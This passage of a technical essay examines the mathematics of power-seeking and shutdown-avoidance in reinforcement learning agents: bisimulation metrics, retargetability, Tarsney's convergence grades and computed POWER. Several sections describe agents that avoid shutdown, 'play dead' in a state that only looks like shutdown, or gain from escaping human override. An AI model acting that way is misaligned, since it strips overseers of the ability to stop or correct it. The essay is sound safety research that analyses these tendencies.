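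Even the lax metric requires more than the power-seeking theorems do. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) describes it as a game between a challenger and a matcher. The challenger picks either of two states and an action there. The matcher answers with an action in the other state and pairs up the possible outcomes, and the challenger collects the difference in reward at each step. In the robot's original world, let *off* and room A have a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The dock and the hall then have equal optimal values, but the distance between them is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, because the challenger can choose "enter room B" at the hall and the dock has no action to match it. The theorems allow the hall this extra option, since they require only that the hall can match every option at the dock, not the reverse.

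### Maps onto a simpler world

An MDP homomorphism maps one MDP to another, merging states and renaming actions while preserving rewards and transition probabilities. Any optimal policy in the smaller MDP can be carried back to the original, where it is also optimal. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) contrasts homomorphisms with metrics, which only give a distance between two states.

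Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto relaxed the definition in 2004 to allow small errors. For the two doors that jam on 1.0% and 1.1% of attempts, an approximate homomorphism could merge them into one door that jams on 1.05%. If rewards in the smaller world are off by at most $\varepsilon_R$ and transition probabilities by a total of at most $\varepsilon$, rescaled optimal values are off by at most $\varepsilon_R+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the bound for a small change in the dynamics. An optimal policy for the smaller world is also near-optimal in the original. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends similar guarantees to some simplified processes that are not MDPs.

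Checking a proposed map takes only one pass through the states and actions. Finding a good one is harder, because there are about 116,000 ways to sort ten states into groups and about 52 trillion ways to sort twenty. The lax metric can help with the search, because two states are at lax distance zero exactly when a homomorphism can merge them, and small distances point to approximate homomorphisms. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) notes that the metric can relax homomorphisms based on symmetries in particular.

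*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) comes closest to measuring distance from symmetry. It takes an irregular MDP and a proposed group of symmetries, and averages the rewards and dynamics over the group to produce a symmetric MDP. The gap between this MDP and the original bounds the error in optimal values. For the two doors, averaging gives 1.05% automatically, so this method would produce the symmetric world that the 4δ result has to assume.

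But averaging works only for symmetries of a whole world. In the robot's original world, the relevant swap leaves room B unpaired. If we average the dynamics over that swap, the dock action for entering room B leads there only half the time. This removes the extra option that produced the majority, so left and right become equivalent and every orbit splits evenly.

### Does an agent that shuts down keep doing so?

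*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) uses bisimulation metrics to study whether an agent that is safe in one environment, such as a test, remains safe in a similar one. The paper covers only one kind of power-seeking, resistance to shutdown. Its model has a set of "safe" states that the agent cannot leave once it enters, which might represent being switched off or handing control to humans.

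Their first result concerns agents with a known reward function. A policy is ε-optimal if its value from every state is less than ε below the best obtainable value. An MDP is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches the safe states in at most $N$ steps on average from any starting state. To compare two MDPs, they use a bisimulation metric to measure the distance from each state to its nearest counterpart in the other MDP, and take the largest of these distances.

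They prove that for every $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe MDP there is some δ such that any MDP within distance δ is $(N+1,\varepsilon/2)$-safe, as long as no unsafe state in the new MDP lies within √δ of a safe one. For example, if nearly optimal agents shut down within 20 steps before the change, agents slightly closer to optimal shut down within 21 steps after it.

The condition about nearby unsafe states rules out what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Suppose the designers' shutdown command leads to a state that looks like shutdown, except that an agent there can choose an action that wakes it with probability δ. They show that this state lies within $\delta/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$ of true shutdown. For δ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, that is less than 0.01. Yet an agent that keeps trying wakes after 10,000 steps on average, and no nearly optimal policy ever reaches true shutdown. The robot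 that someone may switch back on presents the same difficulty. A discounted agent places little value on what happens after such a long wait, so the possibility of waking adds little to a distance based on discounted value.

The paper acknowledges that the safety property may mean little. If designers add a 1/$N$ chance of shutdown to every transition, any agent shuts down within $N$ steps on average. An agent that eventually shuts down may also resist for a while first. The theorem gives no formula for δ, which may be extremely small, and the metric can take a lot of computation. For two MDPs of 100 states each, the worst case is about 100 billion operations per action and round, compared with about 10,000 if the dynamics are deterministic.

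The second result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights no longer change, and does not use rewards. A state consists of an embedding, the list of numbers with which the model internally represents its input, plus facts about the world that the model cannot observe. The actions are the tokens (pieces of text) that the model can produce. Safety is now the probability that the model eventually shuts down.

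The distance between two such MDPs combines how far the embeddings have moved with how much the transition probabilities have changed. It gives more weight to moved embeddings when the model's output is sensitive to them. Gunter and colleagues prove that the probability of shutdown is lower semicontinuous, which means that an arbitrarily small change can make it jump up but not down. It can jump up because a tiny chance of shutdown at every step, in a state that previously never led there, eventually makes shutdown certain. For sufficiently small changes, the probability falls by less than

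$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|$$

per unit of distance. Here $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. The closer λ is to 1, the longer the agent can take to get there. With one safe state, the limit is 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99. A change of 0.001 could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.11 in the first case, while the second limit allows a fall of 10, which is no limit at all for a probability. The authors add that more capable models will be better at telling tests from deployment, which moves the embeddings further apart and weakens the guarantee where it matters most.

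Both results start with an agent that shuts down and show that it still does so after a small change, so neither shows that a power-seeking tendency is stable. The power-seeking theorems are about how many goals in an orbit favour each action, and a world can keep its majority against shutdown while every agent that used to shut down continues to do so. The robot's world also doesn't meet the starting condition of the first result. A robot in room A can never reach *off*, so this world is not $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe for any reward function.

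### Matching a world with its own relabelling

Part of the method carries over to power-seeking. The proof of the first result pairs each state with a close counterpart in the other MDP, shows that paired states have nearly equal transition probabilities, and then compares where the agents end up. For power-seeking, we can pair each state with its partner under an involution in the same world.

This also deals with a mismatch between the metrics and the theorems. A bisimulation metric uses one reward function, whereas the theorems range over all of them. If every reward is zero, all states are at distance zero, and if *off* has a reward of 1 and room A has 0, they are at distance 1. We can't tell from either distance whether the states' dynamics match. But when we swap states, we swap their rewards too, so a state before the swap and its partner afterwards always have the same reward and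 can differ only in their dynamics.

The following adaptation is again a derivation of this kind, not a published result. Let $\phi$ be an involution, and let $D(s)$ measure how badly the partner $\phi(s)$ can fail to imitate $s$:

$$D(s)=\gamma\,\max_a\min_{a'}\Big[u+\sum_x p(x)\,D(x)\Big].$$

For an action $a$ in $s$ and an action $a'$ in the partner of $s$, the probability we can match, $p(x)$, is the smaller of the probability that $a$ leads to $x$ and the probability that $a'$ leads to $\phi(x)$. The unmatched probability, $u$, counts as a total loss. We start with $D=0$ everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly, as with a bisimulation metric. The comparison is one-sided, so extra actions in the partner don't increase $D$.

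For every reward function between 0 and 1, the partner's rescaled value after the swap is at least the value of $s$ before it, minus $D(s)$. By the same argument as for sets of options, goals for which the dock's value exceeds the hall's by more than $2D(\text{dock})$ cannot outnumber those for which the hall's value exceeds the dock's. With the 1% slip and γ = 0.99, $D$ is zero at *off*, because a robot in room A stays there just as reliably. At the dock, $D$ is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The general bound for small changes would give 0.99 here, because it allows for a slip at every step.

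For a proposed involution, each round takes about $|A|^2|S|^2$ operations, or 16 million for 1,000 states and four actions. The modeller still has to find the involution, and nobody has tested how small $D$ would be in a realistic environment.

### Close calls and distant horizons

A distance of this kind gives a guarantee only for goals that clearly favour one direction. With the 1% slip, about 4% of goals with independent uniform rewards favour one direction by 0.02 or less, and the guarantee does not limit how many of these favour shutdown.

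Some of these close calls arise only from the scale of the rewards. Gunter and colleagues note that bisimulation distances depend on that scale, although multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes which policy is best. All members of an orbit contain the same rewards, so we can rescale each orbit to make its lowest reward 0 and its highest 1. Rewards of 0.500, 0.505 and 0.510 then become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the slip no longer matters. But rewards of 0, 0.995 and 1 already fill the range, and in that orbit the slip still reverses the majority. A better metric can't make the claim true for that orbit, so an approximate theorem has to exclude either some orbits or the goals that are nearly indifferent.

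The discount rate matters most when a mismatch recurs. Suppose 0.0005 of the probability is unmatched, either at a single step or at every step forever. The distance $D$ at the start is then as follows.

| γ | Unmatched at one step | Unmatched at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 |
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.047 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.83 |

Once $D$ exceeds 1/2, the guarantee is empty. Other measures weaken in a similar way. In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the distance between states of different MDPs has an upper limit proportional to 1/(1 − γ). In *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats approximate symmetries in continuous time, the error grows linearly with the mismatch and increases as discounting weakens.

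At γ = 1, the usual definition of a bisimulation metric breaks down. If two terminal states give rewards of 0.30 and 0.31 at every step, the undiscounted differences add up to infinity, and the equation that defines the metric may have infinitely many solutions. Zurek and colleagues choose one solution by defining the metric as the value of their game, although that value can still be infinite. For long-run average reward, they prove bounds on differences in value when the best obtainable average is the same from every state. A world with permanent shutdown usually violates that condition, because a robot that is off cannot earn the average available in room A.

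Theorem 6.13 compares such endings. The distance η between sets of RSDs can still be used for that theorem because it requires neither discounting nor equal averages. In the slip example, η is 0.01 at γ = 1, but computing it for a large world requires comparing the long-run behaviour of every policy.

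## Which power-seeking results do without symmetric dynamics?

Another way to deal with irregular dynamics is to derive the power-seeking tendency from something other than a comparison of transition probabilities. Turner's first step in this direction was to compare outcomes instead of states.

### Lotteries over outcomes

Suppose an agent has a finite set of plans, each leading to outcomes with fixed probabilities. The list of probabilities for one plan is called a lottery. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. An outcome can be a state, an object the agent ends up with, or the whole sequence of images that a camera records. RSDs and rescaled visit distributions have the same mathematical form as lotteries, so Turner could reuse his proofs without assuming an MDP.

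If every plan leads to one outcome with certainty, any two lotteries match after relabelling outcomes, just as any two permanent states do. Only the number of outcomes then matters, however irregular the environment. In Turner's pixel example, suppose the agent survives its first action but can then flip only two of the four pixels. It can produce 512 sequences of images, compared with 262,144 if it keeps full control. The larger set contains 512 copies of the smaller one, so in every orbit at least 512 times as many utility functions favour keeping control as favour losing it.

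This also solves the problem with the office clock. If the clock is predictable and an outcome is a complete history, standing still produces one history and shutting down produces another, so the two can be paired.

The drawback is that a typical member of an orbit now gives an unrelated value to every possible history. Such a goal is even less like anything a designer would write down than one that gives every state an arbitrary reward.

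When outcomes are random, the larger set of options must still contain a copy of the smaller. Turner gives a small counterexample without this condition, which can be adapted to Pac-Man. One plan leads to the ghost, and death, with certainty. A second leads to the cherry with probability 0.7 and the apple with probability 0.3, and a third reverses those probabilities. Surviving therefore offers two lotteries and dying offers one. Yet if the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 in some order, dying is best in four of the six arrangements. When the ghost has a utility of 9, for instance, the survivor can get an expected utility of at most 0.7 × 10 = 7. With independent uniform utilities, surviving is still better with probability 0.57, but the claim about every orbit is false.

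### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli changed the other half of the theorems, the assumption that the agent picks the best option. They describe a decision procedure by a function $f(X\mid\theta)$, the probability that the agent ends up with something in the set $X$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The parameter might be a utility function, or the reward function that a training process uses. The procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is one permutation $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

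$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

So whenever the agent favours $A$, permuting its parameter with $\phi$ makes it favour $B$. Every orbit therefore has at least as many parameters that favour $B$ as favour $A$. The $n$-to-1 result requires $n$ permutations. Each must switch the agent's choice from $A$ to $B$ and produce a parameter that is still allowed, and no two may produce the same parameter.

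A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 7 and the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, only the ghost qualifies, so the agent dies. If we swap the utilities of the ghost and the cherry, only the cherry qualifies. If we swap those of the ghost and the apple, only the apple does. Each of the two arrangements that lead to death therefore has two partners that lead to survival, the same four-to-two split as for an optimal agent.

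A lower threshold weakens this. With a threshold of 3, both 10 and 5 qualify. If the ghost has either value, the agent picks it half the time and a fruit half the time, which is a tie. The agent is more likely to pick a fruit only when the ghost has a utility of 0. So two arrangements favour survival, four are ties and none favours death. Turner and Tadepalli use this case, but wrongly state in their caption that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival. The theorem still holds because ties count for neither side.

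They prove similar results for several other rules:

- an agent that picks the worst option;
- a Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks better options with exponentially higher probability;
- an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best;
- a quantilizer, which draws at random from the top fraction of its options.

With the utilities 10, 5 and 0, a Boltzmann-rational agent at temperature 1 chooses the ghost with probability 0.993 when the ghost has utility 10, and survives with at least that probability in the four other arrangements. These rules all depend only on expected utilities, not on the options' labels. A rule that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, because no utility function changes its choice.

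The argument for these rules is short, and it shows where the environment comes in. Suppose $B$ contains a copy of $A$ through an involution $\phi$, and that $\phi$ maps the whole set of available options onto itself. If the agent favours $A$ under the utility function $u$, then

$$f(B\mid\phi u)\ge f(\phi A\mid\phi u)=f(A\mid u)>f(B\mid u)\ge f(\phi A\mid u)=f(A\mid\phi u).$$

The two inequalities marked ≥ hold because $\phi A$ is part of $B$. The equalities hold because relabelling the options and the utilities together does not affect the output of a rule that does not depend on labels. The last equality also uses the fact that an involution is its own inverse. The agent therefore favours $B$ under the permuted utility function.

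The condition on the whole set of options is another symmetry requirement. It fails for the robot in the lobby because one course alternates between the workshop and the lobby.

### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

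On the first move, the player has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four actions as favour climbing down. The proof works by swapping rewards between actions. The same result holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries the actions and then exploits what it has found.

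This tendency is unrelated to survival. If every action except climbing down were fatal, an agent that is retargetable over its first actions would tend to die, whereas the optimal policy for most rewards on final states would climb down and live. Which outcomes a retargetable agent tends toward therefore depends on what the permutations act on.

Next they give a reward to each possible screen after 1,000 steps. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room, because the screens outside it vary in location, score and inventory. The game is deterministic, so the ratio in every orbit is at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down. Here too the options match automatically, because every outcome is certain. They add that in a random setting "the analysis would proceed similarly". However, it would also require the lotteries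 over screens to match, as in Turner's counterexample.

For trained agents, the paper uses a reward that adds a fixed amount for each item held at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, does not explore well enough to leave the first room under any such reward, so permuting the item values cannot retarget it. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. Staying in the first room yields at most a key, while leaving makes a sword available as well. The paper argues that if the algorithm trains an agent that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values will make the agent leave.

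The step is less informative than it looks. Both items have positive value and the agent can hold both, so a reward-maximising agent would always leave to collect the sword and the key. The swap matters only for an algorithm that finds the sword but fails to learn to collect both. Turner and Tadepalli call this part of their analysis semi-formal. Their wider claim that more capable algorithms will be more retargetable is speculation.

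### Has the match really gone?

Retargetability does not require a match between options. In the gamble with probability 0.7515746, for example, a double swap of rewards turned every goal that favoured left into one that favoured right, which is all that simple retargetability requires.

We had to prove that for this one world, though, because the general results for satisficers, quantilizers and the rest all assume that one set of lotteries contains copies of the other. The 1% slip in the hall reverses the majority in some orbits, so an optimal robot in that world is not retargetable over all goals, and no method of checking retargetability could show that it is.

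The definition allows a repair, because the set of parameters need not contain every goal. Suppose we consider only the rewards of the three endings and exclude goals whose middle reward is in the top 1% of the range between their lowest and highest rewards. Every remaining goal that favours *off* gives it the highest reward, and swapping that reward with either room's produces a goal that favours going right and is still in the set. Goals that favour going right therefore outnumber the others by at least two to one in each remaining orbit. If the rewards are independent and uniform, this excludes only 1% of goals. This derivation covers one small world, and for a larger one somebody would have to work out which goals to exclude.

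### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar extended retargetability to learned goals in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that the agent learns a goal consistent with its behavior in training, and that all such "training-compatible" goals are equally likely. They show that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. A higher discount rate increases both the number of retargeting permutations and the share of training-compatible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

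In their environment, the agent must be unable to reach any training state from the new situation. Otherwise, swapping rewards may produce a goal that no longer fits the training, and such a swap doesn't help the proof. Suppose the robot learned in another building, where it always chose a lit room over a dark one. If it can still reach the lit room from the junction, swapping that room's reward with the reward of *off* may give a goal under which it would have chosen the dark room in training. That goal is not training-compatible, so we cannot count it. If the robot cannot get back to the old building, we can permute the rewards in the new one freely.

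*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* lists this among its simplifying assumptions and calls it a significant distributional shift. The assumption is strong, since designers usually try to train agents on situations like those they will face in deployment.

### Resources and persistence

The earliest power-seeking theorem, from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares's *Formalizing convergent instrumental goals* (2016), needs no relabelling of states. According to Thorstad, most other power-seeking theorems build on Turner's model, but this one does not. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the 2016 theorem's environment as a set of separate regions among which the agent divides its resources. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how the resources spent at one step generate new resources for the next.

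Extra resources can make a symmetry unnecessary. If an agent with 20 units can do everything it could do with 10 by leaving 10 unused, its options with 20 units include all its options with 10. The larger set is then at least as good for every goal, so we don't need to count how many goals favor each set.

This works only if the rules guarantee the nesting. Holding resources must carry no penalty, and acquiring them must either carry no penalty or gain the agent more than it loses. Neither condition is guaranteed in an economy where other agents defend what they own. Tarsney argues more generally that results resting on substantial assumptions about the environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence, because that thesis is meant to cover a wide range of situations. He makes the same objection to theorems that assume a discounted sum of rewards.

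In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) gives another argument that does not rely on counting goals. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, an early shutdown makes the goal less likely to be achieved, whatever else the goal involves. Clark concludes that the human power to override an agent lowers the expected achievement of any goal that meets certain conditions, including that the agent regards the goal as settled and does not expect an override to correct its mistakes.

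Clark's argument does not use symmetry, but its premises exclude goals that must be counted in the orbit theorems. A robot whose highest reward is at *off* does not need to keep operating, so the argument does not apply to it. For goals that meet the premises, Clark derives the direction of the incentive but not its size. The argument also cannot establish what share of goals meet them.

### Tarsney's grades of convergence

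Tarsney tries to assume as little as possible about the environment. He uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. At any point in a tree, the agent's possible strategies, including random mixtures of them, determine the set of lotteries over outcomes available to it. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities, and almost never gives every outcome the same utility.

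He distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, and some relation ranks one above the other. The relation is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every permitted distribution.

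He then proposes four definitions of having more power.

| Definition | When one position has more power | Grade that Tarsney claims |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the other offers, and others too | strict |
| Interiority | the other's lotteries all lie inside its set, away from the edge | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | as for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | weak |
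| Permuted interiority | as for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | strict |

The first two need no symmetry. Suppose a weak position lets the agent raise the probability of any one of three outcomes to 50%, with 25% for each of the others, while a strong position lets it reach 60%, with 20% for each of the others. If the agent's utilities for the outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, the weak position is worth 0.625 and the strong one 0.7, so the agent would accept a risk of up to about 11% of the worst outcome to get to the strong position. The strong position is better for every utility function that is not constant.

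Tarsney suggests that survival often increases power by the first two definitions, because a living agent could usually produce the same outcome as its own death by doing nothing. He grants that this takes some idealisation. It also depends on how we describe outcomes. In the robot's world, a robot that sits still in room A never produces the outcome *off*. The running robot can reach every outcome available after shutdown only if the description of an outcome ignores whether the robot is running, or if the robot can still switch itself off later.

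He concedes that real choices rarely if ever have this nested form, since nearly every action closes off something that another action leaves open. The two permuted definitions are meant to cover more cases, but they rely on relabelling again. They allow any permutation, whereas the earlier theorems by Turner and colleagues require an involution.

Tarsney's proof for permuted inclusion relies on the claim that a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its permuted version as the reverse. This is true for involutions, but it can fail when a permutation cycles three outcomes. Suppose one lottery gives the ghost, the cherry and the apple probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a second gives them 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The second is the first with each probability moved along one place, so by his definition the two confer equal power. But the first lottery is better exactly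 when the ghost's utility is higher than the average of the other two. If the utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0, this is true for four of the six ways to assign them to the outcomes.

A distribution concentrated near this orbit therefore gives the first lottery a probability of about two thirds, so the definition is not even weakly convergent. The proof for permuted interiority relies on the same claim, so it fails too. If we slightly enlarge the second position so that it surrounds the second lottery, the second position has strictly more power under permuted interiority, but most agents still choose the first. Both results hold if we require an involution. With this requirement, his permuted definitions are close to the "contains a copy" relation for lotteries, and a mismatch of 0.01 between two probabilities can leave two positions unranked.

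The problem with permutations does not affect his last result, which is that no complete ranking of positions can be even weakly convergent if its strict preferences must also be strictly convergent. Suppose there are three outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. A second position lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving the other two at 20% each.

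An easy-to-please agent, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, gets 1 from the first position and 0.8 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, gets 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. Which position a random agent prefers depends on which kind of utility function is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance about its goals.

Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but that this convergence may predict little because many real options may be unranked. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, since no position is better for any goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody comes close to such power, he expects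 the convergence results to predict relatively little.

I think this is the most useful way to avoid the symmetry requirement, because it replaces an exact condition on probabilities with a large difference in control, which small errors in the model cannot reverse. But it applies only to an agent that can already get close to controlling everything, and the drawbacks and risks of trying still make the attempt less attractive.

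### Computing POWER directly

In a small enough environment, we can calculate POWER directly instead of relying on the theorems. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, did this with Simon Suo in 2022. They drew each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, found the optimal policy for each reward function by value iteration (a standard algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of every state), and averaged the results.

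They placed a single agent in three kinds of grid: a plain three-by-three square, a maze and an irregular grid of 220 cells. The agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it was. Only the square has any obvious symmetry, and the calculation does not depend on that symmetry.

In the small square, the centre has the most POWER and the corners have less. In the maze, a shortsighted agent has the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and least at dead ends. As γ approaches 0, POWER approaches the average of the best reward available at the next step. The agent can choose between two cells at a dead end (stay or go back), three in a corridor and four at a junction with three exits, which gives POWER values of 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 respectively.

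Harris then varied the discount rate from 0.01 to 0.99. For a shortsighted agent, the cells with the most POWER are spread over many local junctions. As the agent becomes more farsighted, they concentrate in a few places near the centre of the maze, from which no cell is far away. For example, two junctions have equal POWER for a shortsighted agent, but the farthest cell is at least 10 steps from one and at most 7 from the other. The same shift occurs in the 220-cell grid.

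This concentration is relative, because the colours in the animated map of the maze run from the lowest to the highest POWER at each discount rate and do not show how large the differences are. Turner and colleagues proved a bound that limits the difference between neighbouring cells to at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the differences disappear, because the agent can reach the best cell from anywhere, and every cell of the small square has a POWER of 9/10.

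Harris also writes that POWER always increases with the planning horizon. This is true in these grids because the agent can stay in any cell, but it isn't true in every environment. We saw earlier a state whose POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as the horizon grows.

Later parts of the work add a second agent. When Harris and his colleague barred the two agents from occupying the same cell, the places useful to each became more aligned if the agents were shortsighted and more opposed if they were farsighted. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a newer computation of POWER in such worlds, and Clark still cites Harris's software as the example of measured power-seeking.

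These computations confirm that POWER follows an intuitive pattern where no theorem applies, but they do not test the claim about shutdown, because the single-agent grids have no terminal state. When a commenter asked about agents with limited lifespans, Harris replied that one could add a "death" state and that the experiment would be interesting. The computations also measure POWER, not the probability that an action is optimal, and the two can diverge, as they did for the porch.

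A computation for one distribution also averages over orbits, which can hide disagreement between them. For example, suppose a maze has 12 cells. Junction X has four exits. Three lead to dead ends, and the fourth leads through one corridor cell to junction Y. Y has two more exits, each leading to a cell with two dead ends beyond it. So X has more neighbours, but Y is more central. We can compare two orbits at γ = 0.5 by averaging over the members of each.

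| Rewards in the orbit | POWER of X | POWER of Y |
|---|---|---|
| one cell has 1, the rest have 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| six cells have 1, six have 0 | 0.996 | 0.985 |

Being central matters more when only one cell is worth reaching. When half of them are, the extra neighbour helps, because having one such cell close by is enough. This is Tarsney's contrast between agents that are hard and easy to please. With uniform rewards, each junction gets a single number, and whichever junction scores higher, the ranking is reversed for one of these orbits.

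We could run the calculation for more distributions, or sample permutations of particular reward functions and count how many favour each action. This would be a reasonable way to study an irregular environment, and we could include the shutdown state that the published grids lack. But there are infinitely many orbits, and uniform sampling rarely lands near the ones where the majority might fail. A finite sample can't establish a majority in every orbit without an argument that covers the unsampled orbits.
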